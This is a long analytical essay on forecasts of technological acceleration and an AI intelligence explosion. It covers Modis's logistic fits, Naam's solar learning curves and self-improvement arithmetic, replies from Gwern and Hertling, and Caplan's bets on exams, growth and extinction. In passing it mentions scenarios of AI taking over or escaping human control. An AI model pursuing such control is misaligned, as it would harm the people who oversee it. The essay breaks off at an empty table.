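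With the later date, Korotayev's equation gives about 38 years for the gap between the last two milestones, compared with 42 on Modis's logistic curve and 45 on the list. An accelerating curve can therefore come almost as close to this crucial interval as a decelerating one. The later date also weakens a test that Modis proposed in 2012. His exponential fit put the next milestone in 2009, and his logistic curve put it in 2033. He took the lack of an obvious candidate as a point in favour of the logistic curve, but on Korotayev's equation the milestone was not due until about 2012.

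The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems. The rate rises more than a hundred-million-fold between the first gap and the last, and a curve that only roughly follows such a large rise can still have an R² close to 1. Modis made a similar complaint in 2006 about the R² values in Kurzweil's book. The two quantities in Korotayev's fit also come from the same dates, since a milestone's gap is part of the time remaining until 2029. The 2029 date is uncertain too, since Panov applied a different method to his own list and got 2004.

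Korotayev nonetheless takes the agreement between the lists as evidence of a real pattern. The agreement is harder to explain if each man merely picked events to suit himself, but the problem of memory remains, because both wrote around 2000 and looked back from the same present. Korotayev mentions in a note that the historian Henry Adams made a similar calculation in 1909. One version put the singularity in 1921 and another put it in 2025.

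Despite his formula, Korotayev does not expect an explosion around 2029. He points to the hyperbola that fitted world population until about 1970. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but it left the curve more than fifty years before that date. Korotayev likewise reads the date in the milestone equation as a sign that acceleration is ending, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun.

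Korotayev agrees with Modis on deceleration, but Korotayev's fit contains no slowdown. He infers it from population and from other studies of economic and technological growth. He also suggests that milestones and population should move together because more people means more inventors, and better technology can support more people. If this is right, invention should stop accelerating once population does. The argument holds only while people do the inventing, and Good and Vinge expected machines to take over.

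### The claim that every exponential is an S-curve

Modis also made a broader argument that does not depend on the milestones. He wrote in his review that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that apparently exponential growth is the early part of a logistic curve. Growth slows as resources run out, he argued, as it does for rabbits eating the grass in a fenced field. He thought Kurzweil had mistaken a mathematical function for a law of nature, and that extending a straight line on logarithmic paper was as naive as extending one on ordinary paper.

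Kurzweil agreed with Modis that each technology eventually levels off, but they disagreed about whether growth as a whole was already leveling off. In 2012 Modis offered several trends as evidence that it was.

The most important was US gross domestic product, which Kurzweil had drawn as an exponential. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic, or S-curve, to the inflation-adjusted figures. The logistic fitted better, with a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. He concluded that the economy had left its exponential path and had nearly reached the midpoint of an S-curve, so growth would gradually slow from 2013. Since the midpoint is half the ceiling, this implies that US output will never be more than about twice its 2013 level.

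The comparison is good evidence that growth did not stay at a single percentage rate, but poor evidence for a ceiling. An economy whose growth falls from 4% a year to 2% and stays there also bends away from the original exponential, and it has no ceiling. Modis compared only two shapes, and one of them had an extra constant that allowed it to bend.

His other cases were weaker. For the number of transistors on Intel's chips, he required the curve to level off by the late 2020s, so the ceiling was an assumption rather than a result. For Microsoft Windows, he noted that the versions after Windows XP had shorter lives and inferred from a theoretical table that the technology would be about 70% to 80% exhausted by 2012. He put the limit on Internet use at 72% of the population in the United States, 67% in the European Union and 33% elsewhere, but added that the last figure could not be permanent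 because many poorer countries had yet to build the infrastructure.

Modis also argued that society restrains runaway trends, often without anyone intending it. In the United States, deaths from car accidents stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about six decades, although the number of cars kept rising. In his most successful example, he used data up to 1988 to predict that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of US deaths, when some other forecasts were catastrophic. Later figures followed his curve until about 1995, and then deaths fell as treatment improved. Because he made the prediction before those figures existed, it counts for more than a curve fitted afterwards. But society may not restrain progress in computing the same way, because people have strong reasons to avoid disease and fatal accidents but equally strong reasons to buy faster computers.

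Kurzweil replied in a comment that the publisher printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He said that most of these examples had nothing to do with his thesis, which concerned the capacity and price-performance of information technology. GDP, car accidents and AIDS are not information technologies, the number of people online has an obvious limit, and transistor counts apply to only one method of computing. He cared about calculations per second per constant dollar, which he said had improved at an increasing rate for over a century. His reply defends his forecast for computers against most of Modis's examples, but it doesn't rule out an economic slowdown while computers keep improving.

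### How far above the knee the ceiling lies

Kurzweil wrote that technology was approaching the "knee" of its exponential curve, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale of the graph changes. But if the process is really an S-curve, he thought, one can estimate how far along it people first notice the explosion, and from that work out how much growth is left.

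The calculation compares an S-curve with the exponential that it resembles at the start. Write the S-curve as L = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. The matching exponential is E = Ke^(r(t − t₀)). Substituting one into the other gives

L = E/(1 + E/K), and therefore (E − L)/E = L/K

The fraction by which the S-curve falls below its exponential thus equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, and 50% below at the midpoint. At 13% of the ceiling it is 13% below, and it can still grow by a factor of 1/0.13, or about 7.7. Modis gives the gap at this point as 15% because he divides it by the S-curve's value instead of the exponential's (0.13/0.87 = 0.15).

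Modis thought nobody could overlook a gap of that size. A process that still looks exponential must therefore be below 13% of its ceiling, so it has at least 7.7-fold growth ahead. To set a maximum, he also assumed that a process below 10% of its final size cannot yet seriously affect society. He compared it to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. A trend that already matters would then have at most tenfold growth left. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis said he could think of no process for which a further factor of 7 to 10 would be particularly worrying.

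His own examples do not stay within those limits, and they shift between the two papers.

| Process | Share of ceiling at the knee (2006) | Growth left | Share of ceiling at the knee (2012) | Growth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8% | 3.6 or 12.5 times | 8% | 12.5 times |
| US oil, cumulative production | 10% | 10 times | 7% | 14 times |
| Transistors per chip | about 3% | about 30 times | about 12.5% | 8 times |

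World population has two values in the 2006 column because Modis could date the start of the population explosion to about 1950 or to the seventeenth century. The transistor figures changed because Gordon Moore, of Moore's Law, first expected five more doublings and later three. The transistor argument is circular, because Modis turned these forecasts of remaining growth (2⁵ and 2³) into shares of the ceiling and then used the shares as evidence of how much growth remains at a knee.

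The seedling premise is also doubtful, because a technology's effect on society depends on how powerful it is now, not on how powerful it could become. Kurzweil estimated from the physics of computation that computers could still improve by a factor of trillions. If he is right, they have reached less than a trillionth of their ceiling, yet they have already affected society. Modis expected people to stop wanting more computing power long before any such limit, as they had stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. The shape of the curve does not support this prediction, which is about demand.

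In 2006 Modis had allowed a larger factor, of up to 100. He applied it to the milestones and found that the rate of change would peak at the fourth future milestone, around 2020. He concluded that the slowdown would most likely begin before 2045, and considered this consistent with his earlier estimate, given how crude the methods were. But the later estimate allows for decades of further acceleration, which his 2002 forecast ruled out.

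### Unknown ceilings and successive S-curves

Data from before an S-curve's midpoint reveal little about its ceiling. In an example from Modis's chapter, a logistic curve fitted to world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion. When Modis fitted one to the figures from the year 0 to 2000, in steps of fifty years, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times as high, which population would reach around 2700. He reported an uncertainty of up to 75% either way on the larger number, but even the bottom of that range is above 400 billion. The error estimate allows for noise in the data but not for the choice of period.

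The same problem affects the milestones, since the logistic midpoint falls at number 27.89 on a list of 28. Modis repeated the exercise with thirteen events selected by the author Richard Coren, and the midpoint fell at 12.83, around 1860. Modis called this very good agreement for such a short list, but also said it must be fortuitous. In both cases the midpoint falls almost at the end of the data, so there are almost no later data to confirm it.

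Even a reliable ceiling may not be final, because another S-curve can begin where the last one levels off. This is Kurzweil's main defence, and Modis had studied such sequences himself. He argued that a larger S-curve encloses the smaller ones and eventually levels off too. His examples were the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways in three waves. He also expected a lull between curves. For microchips and operating systems, he thought the lull would last about twenty years and a new sequence might start slowly around 2030.

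The enclosing curve does not solve the problem, because someone has to estimate its ceiling too, usually from even less of the curve. Modis thought it possible, for example, that new S-curves would follow the one in which population levels off at 9 billion, and he cited a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support a trillion people. A trend could therefore level off and later grow a hundredfold. The lulls do not appear in Kurzweil's record of computing power per dollar, even though it spans several changes of method. Modis's argument is stronger for individual technologies than for a whole field in which engineers keep finding substitutes.

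Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, rejected its pessimism but did not argue about curves. He thought the important questions were how much computation and software superhuman intelligence would require, and whether progress would reach that level. A ceiling at ten times the present level would prevent superhuman intelligence only if the required level were higher still, and Modis did not estimate the required level.

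## Ramez Naam, 2011 to 2014: steady technology trends and the difficulty of self-improvement

Unlike Theodore Modis, who looked for limits to growth, Ramez Naam looked for trends that would continue for a long time. He expected the price of solar power to keep falling exponentially for many years. But in 2014 he argued that AI systems would not improve themselves in a runaway, because each smarter machine would be much harder to build than the one before. The price of solar power had fallen even though each further gain took more effort, so the solar record is a useful check on his argument about AI.

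### Solar prices and the effort behind them

In *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, a 2011 guest post for Scientific American, Naam asked whether solar cells follow something like Moore's Law. The price of solar modules had fallen from $22 per watt of capacity in 1980 to under $3, or by about 7% a year. If the trend continued, modules would cost just over 50 cents a watt in 20 years. Naam expected solar electricity to match the average US retail price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour around 2020, and to cost half as much by 2030 as coal power did in 2011. He cautioned that trends that look exponential eventually level off.

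He turned out to be too cautious. Naam (2015) reported in *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?* that modules already cost 50 cents a watt in April 2015, about 15 years ahead of his projection. He also admitted mistakes that had made solar power look better than it should have. He had assumed that the rest of a solar plant would get cheaper as fast as the modules, he had left out energy storage, and he had compared solar with retail electricity at 12 cents instead of wholesale electricity at 6 or 7.

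His update answered an objection from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. CFR's *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies* pointed out that in half a century the computing power of a chip of a given size had risen more than a billionfold, while the output of a solar panel of a given size had roughly doubled. Naam was comparing gains per dollar, which manufacturers had achieved largely by using less silicon and less energy per watt. A panel can never turn more than 100% of the sunlight into electricity, but its price had much further to fall. The same technology can therefore be near a ceiling on one measure and far from it on another, which makes it hard to infer the limits of progress from a single curve.

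That August Naam began to model the price as a function of total production instead of time. He used Wright's Law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of the total amount ever produced. Naam (2015) estimated that solar electricity became 16% cheaper with each doubling. In *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap*, Naam (2020) found that he had been too cautious again. Solar electricity cost less than half of what he had forecast in 2011, and since 2015 the price had fallen about twice as fast as he had expected. The International Energy Agency's 2010 forecast was more than four times too high.

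Naam attributed his 2015 error mainly to comparing US prices with US solar capacity, although manufacturers learn from production all over the world. When he reran the calculation for the same years with worldwide capacity, he found that each doubling lowered the price by 36%. The two results are consistent if US capacity doubled about two and a half times for every worldwide doubling, which would spread the same fall in price over more doublings and make each one appear to lower the price less.

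Wright's Law also explains why a trend over time can speed up or slow down. Suppose each doubling of total capacity cuts the cost by 30%, the rate Naam used for his 2020 forecast. If capacity grows by 16% a year, it doubles every 4.7 years and the cost falls by about 7% a year. If capacity grows by 40% a year, close to the industry's average from 1998 to 2018, the cost falls by about 16% a year. Each further cut of 30% takes as much new production as all previous production, so the returns to effort diminish steeply, but the price can still fall exponentially as long as production grows exponentially.

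The 2020 forecast has had a mixed record. Naam expected the cost of solar electricity to halve by the time the world had 2,400 gigawatts of solar capacity, about four times the amount at the end of 2019. For the timing, he used the International Energy Agency's growth rate of 16% a year, which implies additions of about 200 gigawatts in 2025. The actual figure was more than 500, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*. Yet the average cost of electricity from new solar plants rose slightly that year, from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. If the world had about 2,000 gigawatts when the year began, Naam's rate of a 30% fall per doubling of capacity implies that the cost should have dropped by about 11%.

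One flat year does not refute a learning curve, but Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for IRENA, also expect smaller declines up to 2035 than in the past, because the technology has matured. Naam warned in 2020 that the price might approach a floor set by land and other resources. He also suspected that cheaper loans and thinner profit margins accounted for part of the fall in auction prices, and neither interest rates nor margins can stay below zero for long. His solar forecasts support fast progress over decades but not a constant rate, since the price fell at 7% a year, then much faster, and then hardly at all.

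### The square-root calculation

In February 2014 Naam argued against runaway self-improvement in two guest posts on the blog of the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross. In the first, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he accepted that people could in principle build minds in software and thought their arrival would be "a big deal". But he rejected Vinge's idea that each machine would produce a better one in less time than its own creation had taken. He argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size.

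His example was computational chemistry, which simulates molecules. An exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which becomes unmanageable with more than a few electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations. In the fastest and least accurate ones, the computing required grows with the square of the molecule's size, so doubling the size quadruples the computing. Researchers started in the 1950s, and by Naam's estimate a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did then, but simulating molecules is still hard.

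In computational chemistry, the benefit of more computing depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the molecule. If the work grows with the square of the size, a trillion times as much computing can handle molecules a million times larger. If it doubles with each extra particle, the same increase allows only about 40 more particles. Naam proposed the first case, quadratic growth, as an analogy for intelligence and worked out what would follow if it held, but he did not claim to know which kind of problem intelligence is.

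His second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, presents a set of growth curves that a reader named Paul Baumbart had calculated in a spreadsheet. Baumbart defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumed that a builder of intelligence 1, such as a human team, can create a machine of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, a machine of intelligence 2 has a difficulty of 2², or 4. A builder of intelligence I can presumably manage I times as much, or 4I. The intelligence of the machine it builds is then

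next = √(4I) = 2√I

The team builds a machine of intelligence 2, which builds a 2.83, which builds a 3.36, which builds a 3.67. The gains are 41%, 19% and 9%, and they keep shrinking. The series approaches a limit of 4, because a machine of intelligence 4 can build only another 4 (2√4 = 4). All the self-improvement after the first machine therefore amounts to one doubling of its intelligence.

If difficulty rises linearly with intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent is only twice as hard to build, and the rule becomes next = 2I. The team builds a machine of intelligence 2, which builds a 4, which builds an 8, and so on without end. If every generation takes the same time, this growth is exponential. More generally, if difficulty is proportional to intelligence raised to the power p, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p − 1)) for any p above 1.

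| Difficulty of intelligence x | 1st machine | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| x^1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| x² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| x³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. "Very close" would have to include a power of 1.1. In the table, the series for that power levels off only at about 2,000 times the intelligence of the original team, and the 25th machine already passes 1,000 times, so people would hardly notice the ceiling. The conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, which Naam had not measured. He had only observed that many real problems are quadratic or worse.

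An arithmetic error in the first version of Naam's opening essay made his case look stronger. He divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied, and so put the successor's intelligence at only 70% of its maker's. He later corrected the figure, making the successor 40% more intelligent than its maker. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen objected to the original figure because a machine that could design only worse machines would do better to copy itself.

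### Intel's feedback loop

Naam also pointed to an existing loop in which machines help design better machines. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and, he guessed, millions of processor cores to design new processors and better design software, which then help with the next generation. This loop has helped drive Moore's Law, but the time for each doubling has stayed roughly constant. Like Damien Sullivan in 1998, Naam considered companies to be superhuman intelligences already, and he noted that none had taken off.

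Intel is good evidence that a feedback loop need not run away. But it fits the quadratic calculation badly, which implies that the gains should have shrunk towards nothing within a few generations of chips. Instead the doubling time stayed constant, which is what the linear rule produces. Perhaps chip design is a problem of roughly linear difficulty. More likely it is harder, and the industry kept up the pace by putting ever more people and money into research, a pattern economists have also found in other fields. Intel would then resemble solar power, where progress has been exponential despite diminishing returns.

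People were also the slow part of Intel's loop. A faster chip speeds up a simulation, but it does not make the engineers think faster or give Intel more of them. The example therefore does not show how the loop would behave if software did the engineers' work.

Naam's partial answer was that the first AI more intelligent than any person would be less capable than all the people and computers that had built it put together, including those who had developed the metallurgy and lithography for its chips. He joked that the organisations involved might offer it good jobs. This is a strong argument against a takeover by one newly built machine, the scenario Hanson also argued against in 1998, but a weaker one against a takeover by many such machines.

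### Time, knowledge, hardware and copies

Gwern's main criticism of the second essay is that it holds resources fixed. In its model, each machine gets the same amount of computing as the last, so each gain is smaller. He suggested asking instead how much more computing each doubling of intelligence takes. That amount may rise steeply, but an AI can keep improving as long as it can get more computing.

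The quadratic rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the team needs a year to build a machine of intelligence 2, and each machine can then work for as long as it needs. A machine of intelligence 4 takes four times as much work, but the first machine works twice as fast as the team, so it finishes in two years. The second machine then takes four years to build one of intelligence 8. Intelligence reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three and 8 after seven. It rises by an average of one unit a year, so the extra working time removes the ceiling but does not produce runaway growth.

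Accumulated knowledge has a similar effect. Under the square-root rule, every machine starts from scratch, but real designers build on earlier work. If the team does 4 units of work and the first machine adds 8, the total of 12 is enough to build a machine with an intelligence of √12, or 3.46. The next two machines reach 5.09 and 6.80, even though each machine works for only one fixed period. The gain in intelligence approaches 2 units per generation, so intelligence keeps rising but its percentage growth slows.

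Extra hardware can change the result more. If R times as much computing lets a builder do R times as much work, the rule becomes 2√(RI) and the ceiling rises from 4 to 4R. If computing power grew by 60% a year, so would the ceiling, and the machines' intelligence would grow exponentially below it. Naam acknowledged that the spreadsheet left out the general progress of Moore's Law, but said it did count hardware that the AI designed for itself. Leaving out Moore's Law makes sense for an explosion that takes days, since little new hardware would arrive in that time, but over ten or twenty years the omission removes the main source of growth.

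The outcome also depends on how much computing power the machines can acquire. If each machine could acquire it in proportion to its intelligence, then R would equal I and the quadratic rule would become 2I, the rule for linear difficulty. Growth would again be exponential, even if every step were as hard as Naam supposed. Still faster growth would require computing power to increase more than in proportion to intelligence, or each generation to take less time than the last. Somebody would have to build the chip factories and power stations, so the delays that More described would apply here too.

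Yudkowsky has called this quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind improves when it applies its thinking to making faster computers and better designs. The spreadsheet assumes a value for it instead of measuring one. Forethought's mathematical study of August 2026 gives Naam some support, since it finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models had implied. The study also treats the time needed for each cycle of the loop as central. But it finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so evidence against infinite growth is not evidence that the doubling time is constant.

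The science-fiction writer William Hertling replied to Naam in February 2014, agreeing that a hard takeoff was unlikely and adding another reason. He imagined a first AI that needs 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 possible improvements to itself. If each takes ten hours to train and two hours to check, one round of tests run one after another would last 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Running the tests in parallel would need many times 10,000 computers, which he thought nobody could supply. Companies have since built far larger computing centres, and they can test many ideas on smaller models first, so his figure is too high for today. But the need to run experiments remains, as More had argued in 1998.

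Hertling nonetheless thought the Singularity was closer than Naam did, because he believed copying AIs could bring it about without self-improvement. With computing power doubling every 18 months, an AI that needed 10,000 computers would need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. By then every computer could run a copy, or a single AI using all 10,000 computers could run up to 10,000 times faster. He compared this with chess, in which millions of computers could already run programs that beat the best human players. He thought people would end up sharing the planet with a civilisation of alien minds, a future unknowable enough to count as a Singularity.

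Hertling's scenario requires hardware to keep improving at the old rate for twenty years and the copies to be useful together, but it doesn't require a machine to design a better one. Ten thousand copies can divide up many separate tasks, but they may all get stuck on the same hard one. The scenario is compatible with Naam's arithmetic about self-improvement, but it weakens the inference from that arithmetic to a distant Singularity.

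### Hard problems and small advantages

Naam returned to the difficulty of research in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 debate with the futurist writer George Dvorsky. He cited NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the problem grows. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. On such problems, he said, exponentially more computing yields something like linear progress. He saw the same pattern in drug development, where "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) describes exponentially slowing progress.

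Gwern answered that these results mostly concern perfect answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Gwern also refers to protein folding, one of the hard problems Naam had named in his first essay. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins by learning from known structures. The exact problem is no easier than before, but chemists can now predict these shapes without solving the equations of quantum mechanics for every atom. Drug development is a better example for Naam, because trials in patients take time and have no obvious shortcut.

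Even where progress is slow, a small lead may be enough to win. Gwern compared Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, the program he considered the strongest in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, so it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time, assuming no draws. He made the same point about brains. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each added neuron presumably contributed less than the one before, but only humans have reshaped the planet.

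Chess also shows how the choice of scale affects the argument. A graph from Princeton's CITP shows chess programs improving in almost a straight line on the Elo rating scale for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. CITP takes this as a sign that exponential inputs can produce only linear progress in AI. But a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. The programs also overtook every human player during this period without any acceleration in their Elo ratings.

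Gwern's examples do not establish that AI will progress quickly. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from simple nervous systems to human brains, and a slight advantage in chess can win the whole game, whereas a slightly better drug or battery usually brings only slightly better results. He claimed only that we can infer little from complexity theory about how powerful AI can become, which is enough to reject Naam's ceiling.

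Some of the disagreement was about words. Naam told Dvorsky that "Singularity" implied a jump to infinity, and that a machine twice as smart as a person would not be one. Dvorsky replied that nobody was predicting infinity, only a rise to a very high level in a fairly short time, and both men were happy to drop the term. Gwern likewise complained that neither Good nor Vinge had required intelligence to increase forever. It only has to level off far enough above the human level, and the quadratic ceiling of 4 is low only if a score of 4 means little in practice. Baumbart's scale does not define what a machine with four times a research team's ability could do.

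### The incentive to build strong AI

Naam gave a separate reason for expecting a long wait. In the summary at the top of his updated first essay, he wrote that "very little strong AI work is happening", because nobody had much reason to do it. By strong AI he meant machines with minds of their own. He asked whether anyone would want a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. He thought customers would prefer a car that just drove well. He also thought that no one really knew how to build a sentient machine, and that investors would avoid the ethical questions, such as whether switching one off would be murder.

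He considered the other route, copying a human brain into a computer, in an essay from his novel *Crux* that he included in the post. An IBM supercomputer had simulated 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as he thought a cat's brain contained, at one six-hundredth of natural speed. Since computers were becoming about 100 times faster every decade, he expected one to run a whole human brain in real time by roughly 2035 to 2040, but he did not treat this hardware trend as a forecast of when anyone would understand the brain. The only scans detailed enough to map the brain's connections required cutting it into extremely thin slices. The simulated neurons also lacked the receptors that drugs act on, and the model had none of the brain's glial cells, which play a part in thinking.

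Hertling disputed the lack of incentive. Governments and companies were already spending billions of dollars on brain research and AI, he wrote, and customers want machines with some initiative. A self-driving car has to find faster routes and avoid accidents, and lonely people might welcome an artificial companion. He added that ethical concerns had not stopped people from building nuclear weapons. In the debate with Naam, Dvorsky predicted an arms race between military powers, as well as a huge commercial industry in which competition would produce increasingly powerful AI. Naam agreed about the arms race and noted that the first country to deploy autonomous drones would have an advantage in battle.

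Naam's claim no longer holds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others now compete to build general-purpose systems, and AI companies use their own models to help develop the next ones. Naam correctly predicted part of the demand, a large market for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions without being sentient. But he mistakenly treated general reasoning and sentience as parts of the same project, when companies could pursue general ability for its commercial value and leave the question of sentience open. Dvorsky had objected at the time that powerful but narrow systems could transform the world without any sentience or humanlike reasoning.

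## Bryan Caplan and the record of economic growth

Bryan Caplan, an economics professor at George Mason University, doubts that AI will transform the economy soon, mainly because spectacular predictions rarely come true. He also bets money on his opinions, and by 2024 he had made more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a page on a forecasting site where visitors predict how his bets will end. He wrote his early posts on AI for EconLog, a blog on the economics site Econlib, and later republished them in his newsletter, Bet On It.

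### Superintelligence, ems and the speed of growth

Caplan wrote in Bet On It's *My Superintelligence Skepticism* that intelligent people do not seem to become more intelligent with age, even if they spend their careers studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off, so a machine that improved itself should make ever smaller gains. The post, which Econlib (2013) published first, disputes the intelligence explosion that Good had described, though it does not use the word "Singularity". Caplan expected superintelligence, if it came at all, to come gradually and in many places.

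Robin Hanson called this a standard economic intuition in *Value Explosions Are Rare* on Overcoming Bias, and largely agreed with it. Like More's comparison with cognitive scientists, the comparison with people is weak because nobody can rewrite a brain. Caplan is probably right that the gains would level off, but he does not say how far above human ability they would stop, and Gwern made the same objection to Naam.

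In 2016 Yudkowsky asked Caplan which steps of the case for dangerous AI he rejected. In *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AI would not automatically be nice and that a machine could harm people without hating them. He disagreed mainly with the claim that AI was likely to become far more capable very quickly.

Caplan came closest to giving a growth figure in his criticism (Econlib, 2016) of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. An "em" is an emulation of a particular human brain, running as software. Hanson supposed that people would copy ems in huge numbers and the world economy would then double every month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. He pointed to a 3D printer that could print half its own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

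In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan called the monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, and that something as simple as zoning law could be enough. Natural resources and good locations are scarce, and people would have to do any essential task that ems did badly. He expected Hanson to reply that ems would settle in the country with the friendliest laws, but he thought even that country would have plenty of rules, especially for a technology that threatened those in power.

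Caplan wrote that he would be "amazed" if ems doubled the growth rate of the world economy. In *Hanson's Predictions*, a follow-up post on Bet On It, he accepted that an em economy would grow much faster than today's, but took this to mean a few extra percentage points a year. The two statements are not quite consistent, because three extra points would double a growth rate of 3%. Both also assume a technology he considered "astronomically unlikely". He does not state the growth rate he expects in any of these posts.

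In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan predicts that AI will be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. This allows for very large changes, as long as they come slowly.

### An exam and the end of the world

After ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his midterm exam in labour economics, Caplan made his first bet on what AI could do. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bet him $500 in January 2023 that AI would do better. By 30 January 2029, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five of them. The AI may take each exam only once, and Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam or a grade is unfair.

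Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73, above the 60 needed for an A, and would have ranked fourth in the class. But it got only 3 out of 10 points on a simple supply-and-demand question about licensing car mechanics. Caplan suspected that its training data included the answers he had posted online, although friends assured him that it did not. So he tried an exam from another course, and he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) that GPT-4 got an A again.

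In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected GPT to get a C on his exams in 2023, a B in 2026 and an equal mix of As and Bs by 2029, so the first A came about six years early. He did not concede the bet, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

The bet tests whether AI can answer exam questions as well as a good student, which has no direct bearing on economic growth, but it did expose a problem with Caplan's method. A commenter on his original post pointed out that someone who always bets against new technologies will be right more than 95% of the time and will miss every one that transforms the world. A base rate is a sensible starting point, but later evidence about the particular technology should be able to outweigh it.

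Caplan describes his bet with Yudkowsky on human extinction in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. As the sceptic, Caplan paid $100 upfront in January 2017, because Yudkowsky could not collect a debt after the end of the world. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

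Doubling his money over 13 years would give Caplan a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. Yudkowsky openly hoped that Caplan's habit of winning bets would help save the world, so the fact that Yudkowsky accepted is weak evidence of how likely he thought extinction was. The bet also has almost no bearing on technological progress, because Caplan would win even if AI ran every company on Earth and output grew by 50% a year, as long as people survived.

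In April 2026 he made a similar bet with Greg Colburn, paying $250 up front for $500 due on the same date. This would earn him about 21% a year above inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan acknowledges that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He thinks this should make believers in doom more willing to bet, but he himself still scoffs at the prospect of extinction.

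### Two bets on world output

Two other bets are directly about growth. Under Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if real gross world product, the world's inflation-adjusted output, exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Caplan would then pay him the value by then of $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought on 27 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of the same shares. They chose shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in the world Barnett predicts. At these stakes, someone who cared only about the number of shares would take Caplan's side if he thought the chance of such growth was below 20%.

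Barnett argues that factories can make computers much faster than people can raise children, and that copying software is cheap. A workforce of AIs could therefore grow very quickly and improve itself as it grows. Caplan again points to bottlenecks, mainly political ones. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when people wait a decade for building permits, and he does not believe any AI could ever persuade regulators to drop their rules.

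Output would have to rise by only 30%, rather than double, for Caplan to lose. The permit example also shares the weakness of More's cases of slow adoption, since a fixed wait postpones growth without lowering its rate. Caplan's comparison with nuclear power, which he thinks regulation has strangled for decades, is stronger because it suggests a lasting limit on how much people can build. One reader replied that countries that blocked AI could lose out to those that allowed it.

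Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic organisations GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, made a broader bet with Caplan. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The parties will adjust both amounts for inflation. Caplan is the judge, but he has agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as autonomous AIs building things in space.

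Output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew by an average of about 7.2% a year, so this bet requires a much lower growth rate than Barnett's. The table shows who would win each bet if the world economy grew at a constant rate.

| Annual growth of world output | Output after 20 years (2024 = 1) | Karnofsky bet | Barnett bet |
|---|---|---|---|
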